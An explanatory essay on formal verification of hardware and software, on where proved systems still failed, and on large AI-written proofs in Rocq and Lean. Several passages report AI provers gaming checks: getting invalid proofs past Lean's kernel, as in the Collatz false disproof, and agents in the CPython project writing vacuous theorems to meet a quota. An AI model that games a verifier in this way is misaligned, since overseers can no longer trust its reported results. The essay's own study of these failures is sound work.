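Suppose a circuit should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1, and it is built as "(a or b) and not (a and b)". An ordinary simulator needs four runs to cover every case. One symbolic run produces the circuit's formula, and the tool checks that this formula agrees with the requirement for all values of a and b. Intel's tools store formulas as binary decision diagrams, a format in which two formulas that always agree have the same representation. Symbolic simulation avoids far more runs for an instruction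 that takes two 80-bit numbers, which has 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs.

The formulas can still grow too large for the computer's memory. To shrink them, engineers can replace some signals with a value meaning "unknown". If the output is still correct, it is correct whether each of those signals is 0 or 1. This is usually not enough for multiplication and division, so engineers divide those calculations into stages and prove each stage separately.

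The Pentium 4, released in 2000, was the first Intel processor whose engineers used proof on a large scale during design. They completed over 10,000 proofs, mainly about floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding. This work exposed more than 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that Intel found before making the first chips. Bentley, in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, believes that Intel's other checks at that stage would have missed about 20 of them. One of them affected multiplication with a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ for random inputs, so a tester running a billion random multiplications per second would wait about 16,000 years on average to see it. Centaur, a smaller chip maker, later found an addition bug that occurred for exactly one pair of numbers.

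Simulating a chip before manufacture is also extremely slow. Bentley reports that several thousand computers simulated about 238 billion processor cycles during the project. A single 1 GHz chip would complete that many in about four minutes. Bentley gives the figure as two minutes, apparently by mistake.

### Replacing tests with proof

When Intel designed the Core i7, it relied on formal proof instead of much of the usual testing for one major component, the execution cluster. This component performs the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations that make up each program instruction. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that the proof took about 20 person-years. The team was about the same size as a conventional testing team would have been, or slightly larger.

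Intel's engineers explain why partial use of proof had seemed not worth the effort. If engineers add proof to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the bugs first and the proof appears to contribute little. Gradually reducing the tests does not work well either, because random tests are useful partly for reaching situations that nobody thought to list. Engineers who want that benefit must still test the parts they have proved. Intel therefore kept early and moderate testing but abandoned the large programme of random tests meant to cover every listed situation.

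The proof missed five bugs. Intel found two of them by simulating the whole chip before manufacture, while the other three reached the first silicon and had to be fixed before production. That was still the lowest number for any cluster in the design. Two of the five were in logic the team had not finished verifying, and incorrect specifications caused the rest. In one case, the circuit and its specification matched because both had inherited outdated behaviour from an earlier processor. In another, the cluster correctly followed an agreed procedure for communicating with the memory circuits, but the procedure gave the wrong result.

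Intel's 20 person-years are close to seL4's total, but they covered a far larger design. Intel's clusters usually contain a few hundred thousand lines of hardware description. At 200,000 lines, Intel would have verified 10,000 lines per person-year, compared with about 700 for the seL4 proof if the tools had already existed. The comparison is rough because a line of hardware description is not equivalent to a line of C, and Intel reused methods and code from earlier processors. But the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference in difficulty.

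Much of that difference probably comes from how well the work divides. The team could verify most microinstructions separately, each against its own specification, and used symbolic simulation for most of the reasoning. The control logic that connects them was harder to verify. Its proof needed about 800 invariants, largely because the chip switches off parts of itself to save power.

Kaivola and colleagues report that later projects were considerably easier because the team could reuse its specifications and strategies. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that such proofs had been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

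### Whole processors

A processor can run programs incorrectly even if its arithmetic unit is correct. Modern processors work on several instructions at once, so an addition may need a number that an earlier instruction has calculated but not yet stored. If the control logic supplies the previously stored number instead, the processor will add the wrong values.

Arm, whose designs are in most mobile phones, looks for such mistakes by comparing its processors with a formal description of their instruction set. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. A tool tests an instruction placed among other instructions. It uses the formal description and the contents of the registers before the instruction to calculate what they should contain afterwards, then compares the answer with what the processor design produces. Reid,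 Chen and colleagues applied the method to eight processors, and in each they found bugs that would have been hard to find by conventional simulation.

The specification is much longer than the rule for rounding. One formal description of Arm's 64-bit instruction set is about 23,000 lines long, nearly five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. Arm can justify the work because the same description serves many processors and programs depend on it staying stable.

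RISC-V, a newer and simpler instruction set that anyone may use, is easier to verify. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* describes proofs by the verification company Axiomise that found bugs in designs other engineers had already verified and sent for manufacture. The earlier verification was evidently less thorough, though Axiomise sells this service and so has an interest in such results.

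A processor can compute correct results and still leak secrets. After researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets through side effects such as timing, Intel's engineers used symbolic simulation to look for leaks in an execution cluster. Bar Kama and Kaivola report finding possible leaks nobody had known about, in a component that Intel had been proving correct for years. The earlier theorems covered the results of instructions and did not rule out leaks.

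These proofs also don't cover physical faults. Some of Intel's 386 processors multiplied incorrectly only at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed, because the circuit's layout left too little electrical margin. A proof about 0s and 1s assumes that every transistor switches as intended, so chip makers still test finished chips. Kaivola and colleagues accept that engineers cannot model every physical effect in advance.

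### What carries over to neural networks

The methods used at Intel and AMD should suit AI chips well, because these chips spend most of their time multiplying and adding. The specification needs some extra care. IEEE 754 fixes the result of each addition, but a network layer may add thousands of products, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. If results are rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. A specification for an AI chip must therefore fix the order or limit the error. Either is possible, and Harrison's proofs for functions such as sine show how to work with an error bound.

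Learned weights, like the entries in the Pentium's division table, are stored numbers, and a chip can process either perfectly and still give a bad answer. The mathematics of division determines which digits are acceptable in each entry of the table, so an engineer can prove that an entry is wrong, but there is no comparable rule for the weights in a language model. Retraining also changes the weights, so a proof about the old ones may not hold for the new ones. Intel and AMD could spread the work of their proofs over decades of processors because the rule for rounding stayed the same.

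## What went wrong in systems that had been proved correct

Intel missed five bugs when it proved the Core i7 execution cluster correct. Researchers have looked for similar misses in proved software, usually by testing it as they would any other software, and have found many faults, almost always outside the code that the proofs covered.

### Random testing of a verified compiler

Compilers suit this kind of test because many of them do the same job, so their results should agree. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which writes random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran each compiled version. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

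One of the 11 was CompCert, the C compiler with a Rocq proof. Csmith exposed six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not yet cover. One involved the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). In C, the part in brackets is a signed 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the result false.

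Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, so it did not rule out this error. No wrong program resulted, because the assembler, the tool that turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the instruction. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of inputs that made CompCert crash.

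The middle end of a compiler, which rearranges a program to make it run faster, accounted for at least 49 of the 79 bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM. In CompCert, where the proof covers the middle end, they found no middle-end bugs. CompCert's developers responded to the reports partly by extending the proof into the front end, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code, despite about six CPU-years of testing. However, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory, so the test provides little evidence about those features.

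Another decade of use gave the same result. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the bugs found in CompCert and two variants of it, and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, where unverified code expands and prints the processor instructions. For example, the code that expands a memory-copy operation sometimes produced wrong instructions on four types of processor, because it made a wrong assumption about which registers could be the same.

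Some of the specifications examined were wrong but did no harm. CompCert lists the registers that each complex operation overwrites, and several of these lists were incomplete. The compiled programs still worked because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers, proved it correct, and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

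Engineers who rely on CompCert can avoid the language extensions that its proof leaves out. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers compile with CompCert and strictly avoid these extensions.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The hard part of such a system is the protocol, the rules that keep the servers consistent when messages are lost or machines crash. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, the team found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

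Eleven of the bugs were in what the researchers call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Eight were in Verdi and three in Chapar. Verdi saved a new snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost the data. It also separated commands with line breaks but did not check for them inside a client's text, so a client could hide an extra command in an ordinary request. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

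One of Verdi's shim-layer bugs involved a function generated from verified code, which built a list of everything a recovering server had missed. If that server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server helping it recover. The function was logically correct, but the proof assumed unlimited memory.

Three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools, and two of them together made the tools report any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The package included a 64-bit SMT solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed when it started. A build script then read the line of output showing no errors and stopped before the line showing the crash. Neither bug was in the part of the verifier that does the reasoning.

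The remaining two bugs were in specifications. In Chapar, a check in an example program tested the wrong variable and so always passed. IronFleet's specification did not require that a request sent twice take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicates, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider this requirement part of the property they had set out to prove. Users could still have wrongly assumed that the proof covered duplicate requests.

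To see what the proofs had prevented, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs. They found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This is good evidence that proof helped, although the researchers warn against comparing bug counts between small prototypes and large products. But protocol bugs made up only 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. About 70% were in data storage and management tools, which the three verified systems either lacked or left unproved.

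### A proved handshake and an insecure network

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof about Wi-Fi's security protocol. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens presented KRACK, an attack that let someone nearby decrypt Wi-Fi traffic. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) calls the vulnerability straightforward and asks how it got past a proof.

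When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. The device installs the key after the third message and starts numbering its packets. For each packet, it combines the key and the packet number into a string of random-looking bits, k, and sends the text p as c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ.

If the fourth message of the WPA2 handshake gets lost, the access point resends the third. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key and restarting the packet numbers. An attacker could therefore block the fourth message to make a device encrypt two different packets with the same keystream, k. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels k and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts, c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂. If the attacker can guess one packet, such as a standard web request, they can compute the other.

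The KRACK attack didn't reveal the key, so the theorem that the handshake keeps the key secret remained true. The encryption method had its own proof, which assumed that no packet number repeats under the same key. Nobody had proved that this assumption held when the encryption was combined with the handshake. Galois's *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* describes the result as a total loss of the privacy that the protocol was meant to provide. Checking either proof by computer would not have helped, because both were sound.

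### Isolation proofs and timing

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, discuss a proof that programs on an Arm processor cannot leak information to one another. The proof's model includes the contents of registers and memory but no clock, so the theorem covers only attackers who cannot measure time. They note that almost all large proofs of this kind have the same limit.

Real attackers can measure time. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs share. An attacker can fill the cache with its own data, let the victim program run, and then time how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means the victim displaced some of the attacker's data, which reveals roughly which addresses the victim used. If the victim looked up a table entry whose position depends on a secret key, the attacker learns something about the key.

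Spectre, the attack that sent Intel's engineers looking for leaks, exploits guesses that processors make to save time. Suppose a program reads the i-th entry of an array only after checking that i is within the array. The processor may guess that the check will succeed and read the entry early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the result, but the cache has already changed. Murray and van Oorschot point out that before January 2018, an engineer could have modelled this code and validly proved that it affects only the parts of the cache that belong to its own variables. That conclusion would have been false for real processors because the model did not include guessing.

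Another attack, row-hammer, reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. This violates the assumption, implicit in nearly every proof about software, that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Such assumptions are hard to spot because a reader would have to notice what is missing from the model, and the Arm model is about 7,000 lines long.

A better model can turn some of these assumptions into theorems. *Granite* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs that a processor design obeys a contract of about 700 lines, which states what each instruction computes and what its execution may leak. Users no longer have to trust the processor design, including its branch predictors, which make the kind of guess that Spectre exploits. They still have to trust a simplified model of the memory system, the program that prints the circuit, and the contract, which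 may omit a side effect that someone later finds.

### Faults in Lean in 2026

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 search for bugs in the Lean version of zlib, which has a theorem that decompression recovers the original data. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, look for bugs without telling it that the code was verified. Claude used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs, and found no memory errors in the compiled Lean code in about 105 million runs.

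One of the two bugs found was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it therefore reserves only 23 bytes, but still lets the program read in as many bytes as the input contains, overwriting the memory that follows. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this, and every version of Lean at the time had the fault. The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make it request more memory than any computer has.

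Faults in Lean's kernel followed in the summer. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel. The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture came a week later and was more serious, because it could also get an invalid proof past the recommended method of checking untrusted proofs. Lean's August release fixed several more bugs, some of which could also get past that method unless users added an external checker.

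An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the Collatz disproof, though it did not have the kernel's bug. The developers explain how in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When a proof defines a new data type, Lean's kernel builds a simplified version of it. The simplified version left out parameters it didn't need, and the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but an older version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that left a name inside one kind of expression unverified. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a parameter that the kernel didn't check.

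If two checkers each miss one accidental error in 1,000, independently of each other, both will miss only one in a million. That calculation fails once someone searches for an invalid proof that both accept. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally prove a false theorem without noticing. AI models that write proofs weaken this argument, because they may try anything the checker accepts. Ramana Kumar produced the Collatz disproof with AI assistance, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, responded that such exploits would keep happening, according to Openwall.

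### What the new checkers remove from the trusted base

In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional checkers. A single command runs all four on the same proof and reruns the official kernel in a sandbox, away from the project's own code.

| Checker | What users no longer have to trust | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
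| Official kernel, rerun in a sandbox | That the project's code left the running kernel alone | The kernel's own code |
| Official kernel with hardened memory | That memory errors did not silently change the answer | The kernel's logic |
| nanoda, written separately in Rust | That the official kernel is free of bugs of its own | That no proof exploits a different bug in each |
| lean4lean, modelled on the official kernel | Less for now, as its verification is unfinished | Design mistakes that it shares with the official kernel |
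| con-leche, written in Lean and proved consistent | That programmers made no logical mistakes in the checker | Lean's compiler and runtime, and the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof |
| con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche | Lean's compiler and runtime as the only way to run the check | The Rust compiler, and the tool that relates Rust code to Lean |

"Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under close human supervision. The proof depends on the official kernel, which checked it, but a mistake would now have to get past that kernel and also leave con-leche with a usable bug. Con-ron covers the kind of runtime fault that fuzzing exposed in April, since the Rust and Lean runtimes are unlikely to share one. The extra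 assurance takes little time, as con-leche checks Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

Using several checkers adds less assurance when one copies another's design. In July, Lean4lean had the same bug as the official Lean kernel because its code for handling data types was translated from the official code.

None of the checkers can verify that a theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The post also reports that of 290 OpenAI papers published with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it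 did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

### Where the faults were

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into formal models of system components, components with no formal model, and the tools that check proofs. A fault in any of these three, or in the specification, can leave a proof that looks valid but doesn't provide the intended assurance. The table sorts the bugs from the three testing studies into these four categories, leaving out CompCert's crashes.

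| Location | CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | Distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | Lean's zlib (kirancodes.me) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Environment model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified code | 6 | 11 | 2 | 19 |
| All | 8 | 16 | 2 | 26 |

Unverified code accounts for 19 of the 26, but some of these could go in another row. Chapar's network bugs, for instance, count as mistakes in its code if the network model was right, but as mistakes in the model if the code was meant to run on an ordinary network.

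The totals also depend on how people searched for faults. Fuzzing and random testing are good at finding crashes and wrong answers but poor at finding requirements that nobody wrote down. KRACK and Spectre, which both count as faults in the environment model, were found by researchers with a new idea. At Intel, where the team had tested the surrounding circuits heavily, specifications caused three of the five escaped bugs. Specifications and models therefore probably account for a larger share of faults than the table suggests, especially in mature systems.

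Faults in unverified code are at least fairly easy to look for. The interface code in the distributed systems was only a few hundred lines long, and the test tools that Fonseca and colleagues built for it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby have a way to turn this record into a failure rate. They call the chance that software contains no faults its probability of perfection. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, calculate the failure rate by multiplying the chance that the software is faulty by the chance that faulty software fails on a given use.

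For proved software, let w be the chance that the specification or some other part of the trusted base is wrong, and f the chance of failure per use if so. If nothing is wrong, the theorem rules out failure, so

P(failure) ≤ w × f + (1 − w) × 0 = w × f.

Suppose w is 5% and testing suggests that f is at most 1 in 1,000. Then the chance of failure per use is at most 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 60,000 failure-free trials. The true risk may be lower, because a wrong assumption can be harmless, as CompCert's incomplete lists of registers were.

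The per-use figure can be misleading when a system runs for a long time. The chance of getting through n uses without failure is at least (1 − w) + w(1 − f)ⁿ. For 10,000 uses, this bound is almost exactly 95%, because a faulty system would nearly always fail at least once. As n grows, the chance of at least one failure approaches w.

A good track record helps. If a system has already worked r times, let x be the chance that a faulty one would have done so. The chance that it fails at least once in the next r uses is then

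w × x × (1 − x) / (1 − w + w × x).

If f is large, the first r uses would probably have exposed the fault, and if f is tiny, the next r uses probably won't expose it. For w = 5%, the worst case lies in between, at x ≈ 0.49, and gives a probability of 1.3%. That is an upper bound for every f, so nobody needs to estimate f. With no confidence that the system is free of faults (w = 1), the formula reduces to 1 − x, which can be close to 1. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends such pessimistic results on the grounds that they show what the evidence has not ruled out.

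The estimate then depends on w, and 5% is a guess. Showing with 95% confidence that w is below 5% would take 59 comparable systems with no faults in their trusted bases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But CompCert, Lean's zlib, all three distributed systems and seL4 each turned out to have at least one. seL4's developers report on its website that no one has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but that small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

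An estimate of 5% could still be reasonable for a narrow claim with a small, heavily tested trusted base, such as a theorem about one arithmetic circuit. For a newly verified server, 50% or more would be easier to defend. If f stays at 1 in 1,000, increasing w from 1% to 100% raises the bound from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test whether assessors can judge this kind of probability at all.

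Repairs should not raise confidence too quickly. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites Littlewood and Wright's result that it is more cautious to keep a failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start again with a clean record. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, but more kernel bugs were found in August.

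The calculation also assumes that failures occur by chance. Against an attacker who knows about the fault, f becomes 1, so the bound rises from 1 in 20,000 to w, which is 1 in 20.

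## How AI-written proofs changed the cost

For decades, proving software correct was expensive mainly because it took so much of a few specialists' time. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would soon take over much of that work. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, which is a serious problem when a person has to catch the mistakes. In a proof assistant, the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again, so failed attempts do no harm if a later one succeeds.

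Kleppmann, a computer scientist, also argued that for most software, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If proofs became cheap, they would cost less than the bugs for many programs. He expected the difficulty to move to writing the specification, which he thought was much quicker than writing a proof.

He was too confident in calling it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, since several people did so in Lean the following summer. But the main prediction came true quickly. Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (November 2026) that AI had made formal verification mainstream, though he warned that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

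### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, ran the project with the most proved programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks.

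A fuzz-test entry point is a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the function might parse the bytes, print the result and free the memory. The test fails if any of the fuzzer's inputs makes the program crash, misuse memory or violate an assertion, a condition a developer wrote into the code.

The theorem keeps the same pass condition but covers every input up to a size limit:

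*For every byte string b shorter than 64 MB, running P on b ends in a normal exit.*

Here P is the compiled program, a sequence of RISC-V instructions. "Running" P means executing it in a mathematical model of the processor and of how Linux responds to the program. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could try only a tiny fraction of them.

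A simplified example shows how one proof can cover every input. A program reads one byte, n, and then copies the next n bytes into a 16-byte buffer. The proof needs an invariant for the copying loop: before the program writes byte number i, counting from 0, i is less than n and n is at most 16. If the program has already rejected any n above 16, the invariant holds and every write stays inside the buffer. The proof doesn't depend on the values of the copied bytes, so it works for all of them.

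If the program doesn't check n, then n can be as large as 255 and the invariant cannot be proved. The step where the proof gets stuck shows where to look for an input that triggers a bug. Here, an input that starts with 17 and has 17 more bytes makes the program write one byte past the end of the buffer. A stuck proof doesn't establish a bug, because the prover may have chosen a poor invariant. Running the program on the suspicious input shows whether the bug is real.

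Claude found and patched bugs this way, and Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. After a patch, the theorem applies to the patched program, so people who use the library are no safer until its developers accept the change and release a new version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications of targets it could not prove, so the 239 entry points are the successes from a larger set of attempts.

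The proofs are very long. One reported total is about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per entry point, while Keles gives a billion lines for the project, though the two counts may cover different things. For cJSON, a small JSON library, the reported figures are 391 lines of C and 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, some 80 times seL4's ratio, for a much weaker property.

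The ratio is so high partly because the theorem is about machine instructions, and one line of C can compile to many of them. The compiled program also includes whatever it uses from the standard C library, such as the code that allocates memory. A person would look for general lemmas to keep the proof short, since every line takes effort to write, but Claude has much less reason to do so. Writing 180 million lines at the seL4 team's pace would take 12,000 person-years, though a human team would write a shorter proof.

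### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

Anthropic and Theorem could prove so many theorems in a few weeks partly because they needed only one general property, that the program exits normally. This property makes sense for both an image decoder and a JSON parser, and the libraries' developers had already written the fuzz tests, so nobody had to specify what any of the 123 libraries was supposed to do.

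The property is therefore weak. A program that ignores its input and exits immediately satisfies it, as do a JSON parser that treats every file as empty and the sorting function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. seL4's proof, by contrast, shows that the kernel does what its specification requires on every call.

How much the theorem establishes about a library depends on what its fuzz test checks, so developers can strengthen the theorem by adding assertions to the test. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the no-crash theorem implies that no data is lost, at least for inputs under 64 MB.

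Each theorem covers only the code reachable from its entry point, running on a single thread with a fixed memory budget. It also covers only the RISC-V version, while most laptops, phones and servers have x86 or Arm processors. Compiling the same source code for those processors produces different instructions, which the theorem does not cover. Some of the benefit still carries over, because fixing a bug in the source code usually fixes it on every processor.

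Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler, and the same method works for programs written in many languages, as Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's project covers x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. On October 30, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about a whole Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program of this kind.

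Google soon showed that AI-written proofs can establish much stronger properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the library that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The theorems cover the unmodified Arm machine code. One establishes forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. A program that ignored its input would not satisfy a useful specification of Signal. The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines, far fewer than in the no-crash project, but people had to guide the agent that wrote the specifications.

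### Copying CPython into Lean

Some programs have no specification to start from. Python has a reference manual, but in practice the language is defined by CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. CPython consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large standard library. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean and prove theorems about the copies.

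An agent first copies a function line by line, including its error messages and the way its numbers wrap around when they get too large. It then runs the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, and any disagreement means the copy is wrong. The agent states and proves a theorem only after this test. A second agent, which did not do the work, compares the result with the original and looks for faults.

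The first attempt went badly, although Lean accepted every proof. Andrews and Zhang had asked for at least one theorem about each function. A separate review of some of the functions rejected more than half of them, and in one file it accepted only 21%. Many theorems were true but useless. For example, one function counts the numbers in a range, so for 0, 3, 6, 9 it should return 4. An agent could prove that *if* the function returns a number, that number is at least zero. A function that always crashes also satisfies this theorem, because it never returns anything.

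The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy the theorem. For the range function, the theorem "it always returns the right count" rules out versions that crash, return 0 for very large numbers or are off by one when counting down. Getting theorems of this quality took several rounds. In the file that implements Python's enumerations, the number of accepted functions reached 35 out of 39 in the third review, fell to 29 in the seventh and ended at 37 after the ninth. The number falls when a reviewer finds that an accepted theorem doesn't match how Python actually behaves and withdraws everything that relied on it.

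By November 9, 2026, the project had 613,318 lines of Lean, 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and 4,071 accepted functions, or about 150 lines per function. It covered 16% of CPython. The theorems usually specify more of a function's behavior than a no-crash theorem would, but they are about Lean copies, and only testing connects the copies to the C code. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs apply directly to compiled instructions, as a model of the processor interprets them.

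The project also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory when someone runs ordinary Python code. A bug report is useful however the bug was found, because developers can reproduce the failure in the real program. Cheap formalization can therefore be worth doing to find bugs, even when the theorems provide little assurance.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

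The clearest record of what a very large AI-written proof costs is the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of the theorem in 1995, and number theorists do not seriously doubt it. The AI's task was to write the proof out in Lean with every step explicit, which mathematicians had expected to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the formal proof between August 7 and 17, 2026. The version checked that month had 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines, of which some 2.5 million were generated boilerplate. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

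Earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They later succeeded using Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics. It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, so an agent can see what still needs a proof. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse one another's results.

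Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished that evening.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the same theorem by hand, looked for signs of cheating because people had recently found ways to fool Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100, which defined a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. Buzzard concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

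### What the tokens cost

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The successful Fermat run used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web multiplies this by Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million tokens and gets $300,000. Each theorem therefore took about 200,000 tokens, or $10, and each line of proof cost a little over 2 cents. The run produced about 460 tokens per line of proof, far more than a typical line contains, so most of the output was presumably reasoning, failed attempts and messages between agents.

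The $300,000 estimate uses list prices, and Anthropic pays less than list price to run its own model. An outside customer might have paid more, because agents repeatedly reread their files and earlier messages, and companies charge for that input too. The estimate also leaves out staff time, earlier failed attempts and the computers that checked the proof. Buzzard found that the proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, on a 96-core machine.

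The $300,000 in tokens would pay for one to two person-years at the rates in the seL4 accounts. Buzzard's own grant is £1 million over five years, so at $1.30 to the pound the tokens would cost a little less than a quarter of it, though he has wondered whether Anthropic spent more than he was given. His grant also commits him to adding well-organised number theory to Mathlib and producing an explorable guide to the modern proof, and Claude's 13 million lines do neither. It is therefore uncertain how much money Claude saved, though it clearly saved time.

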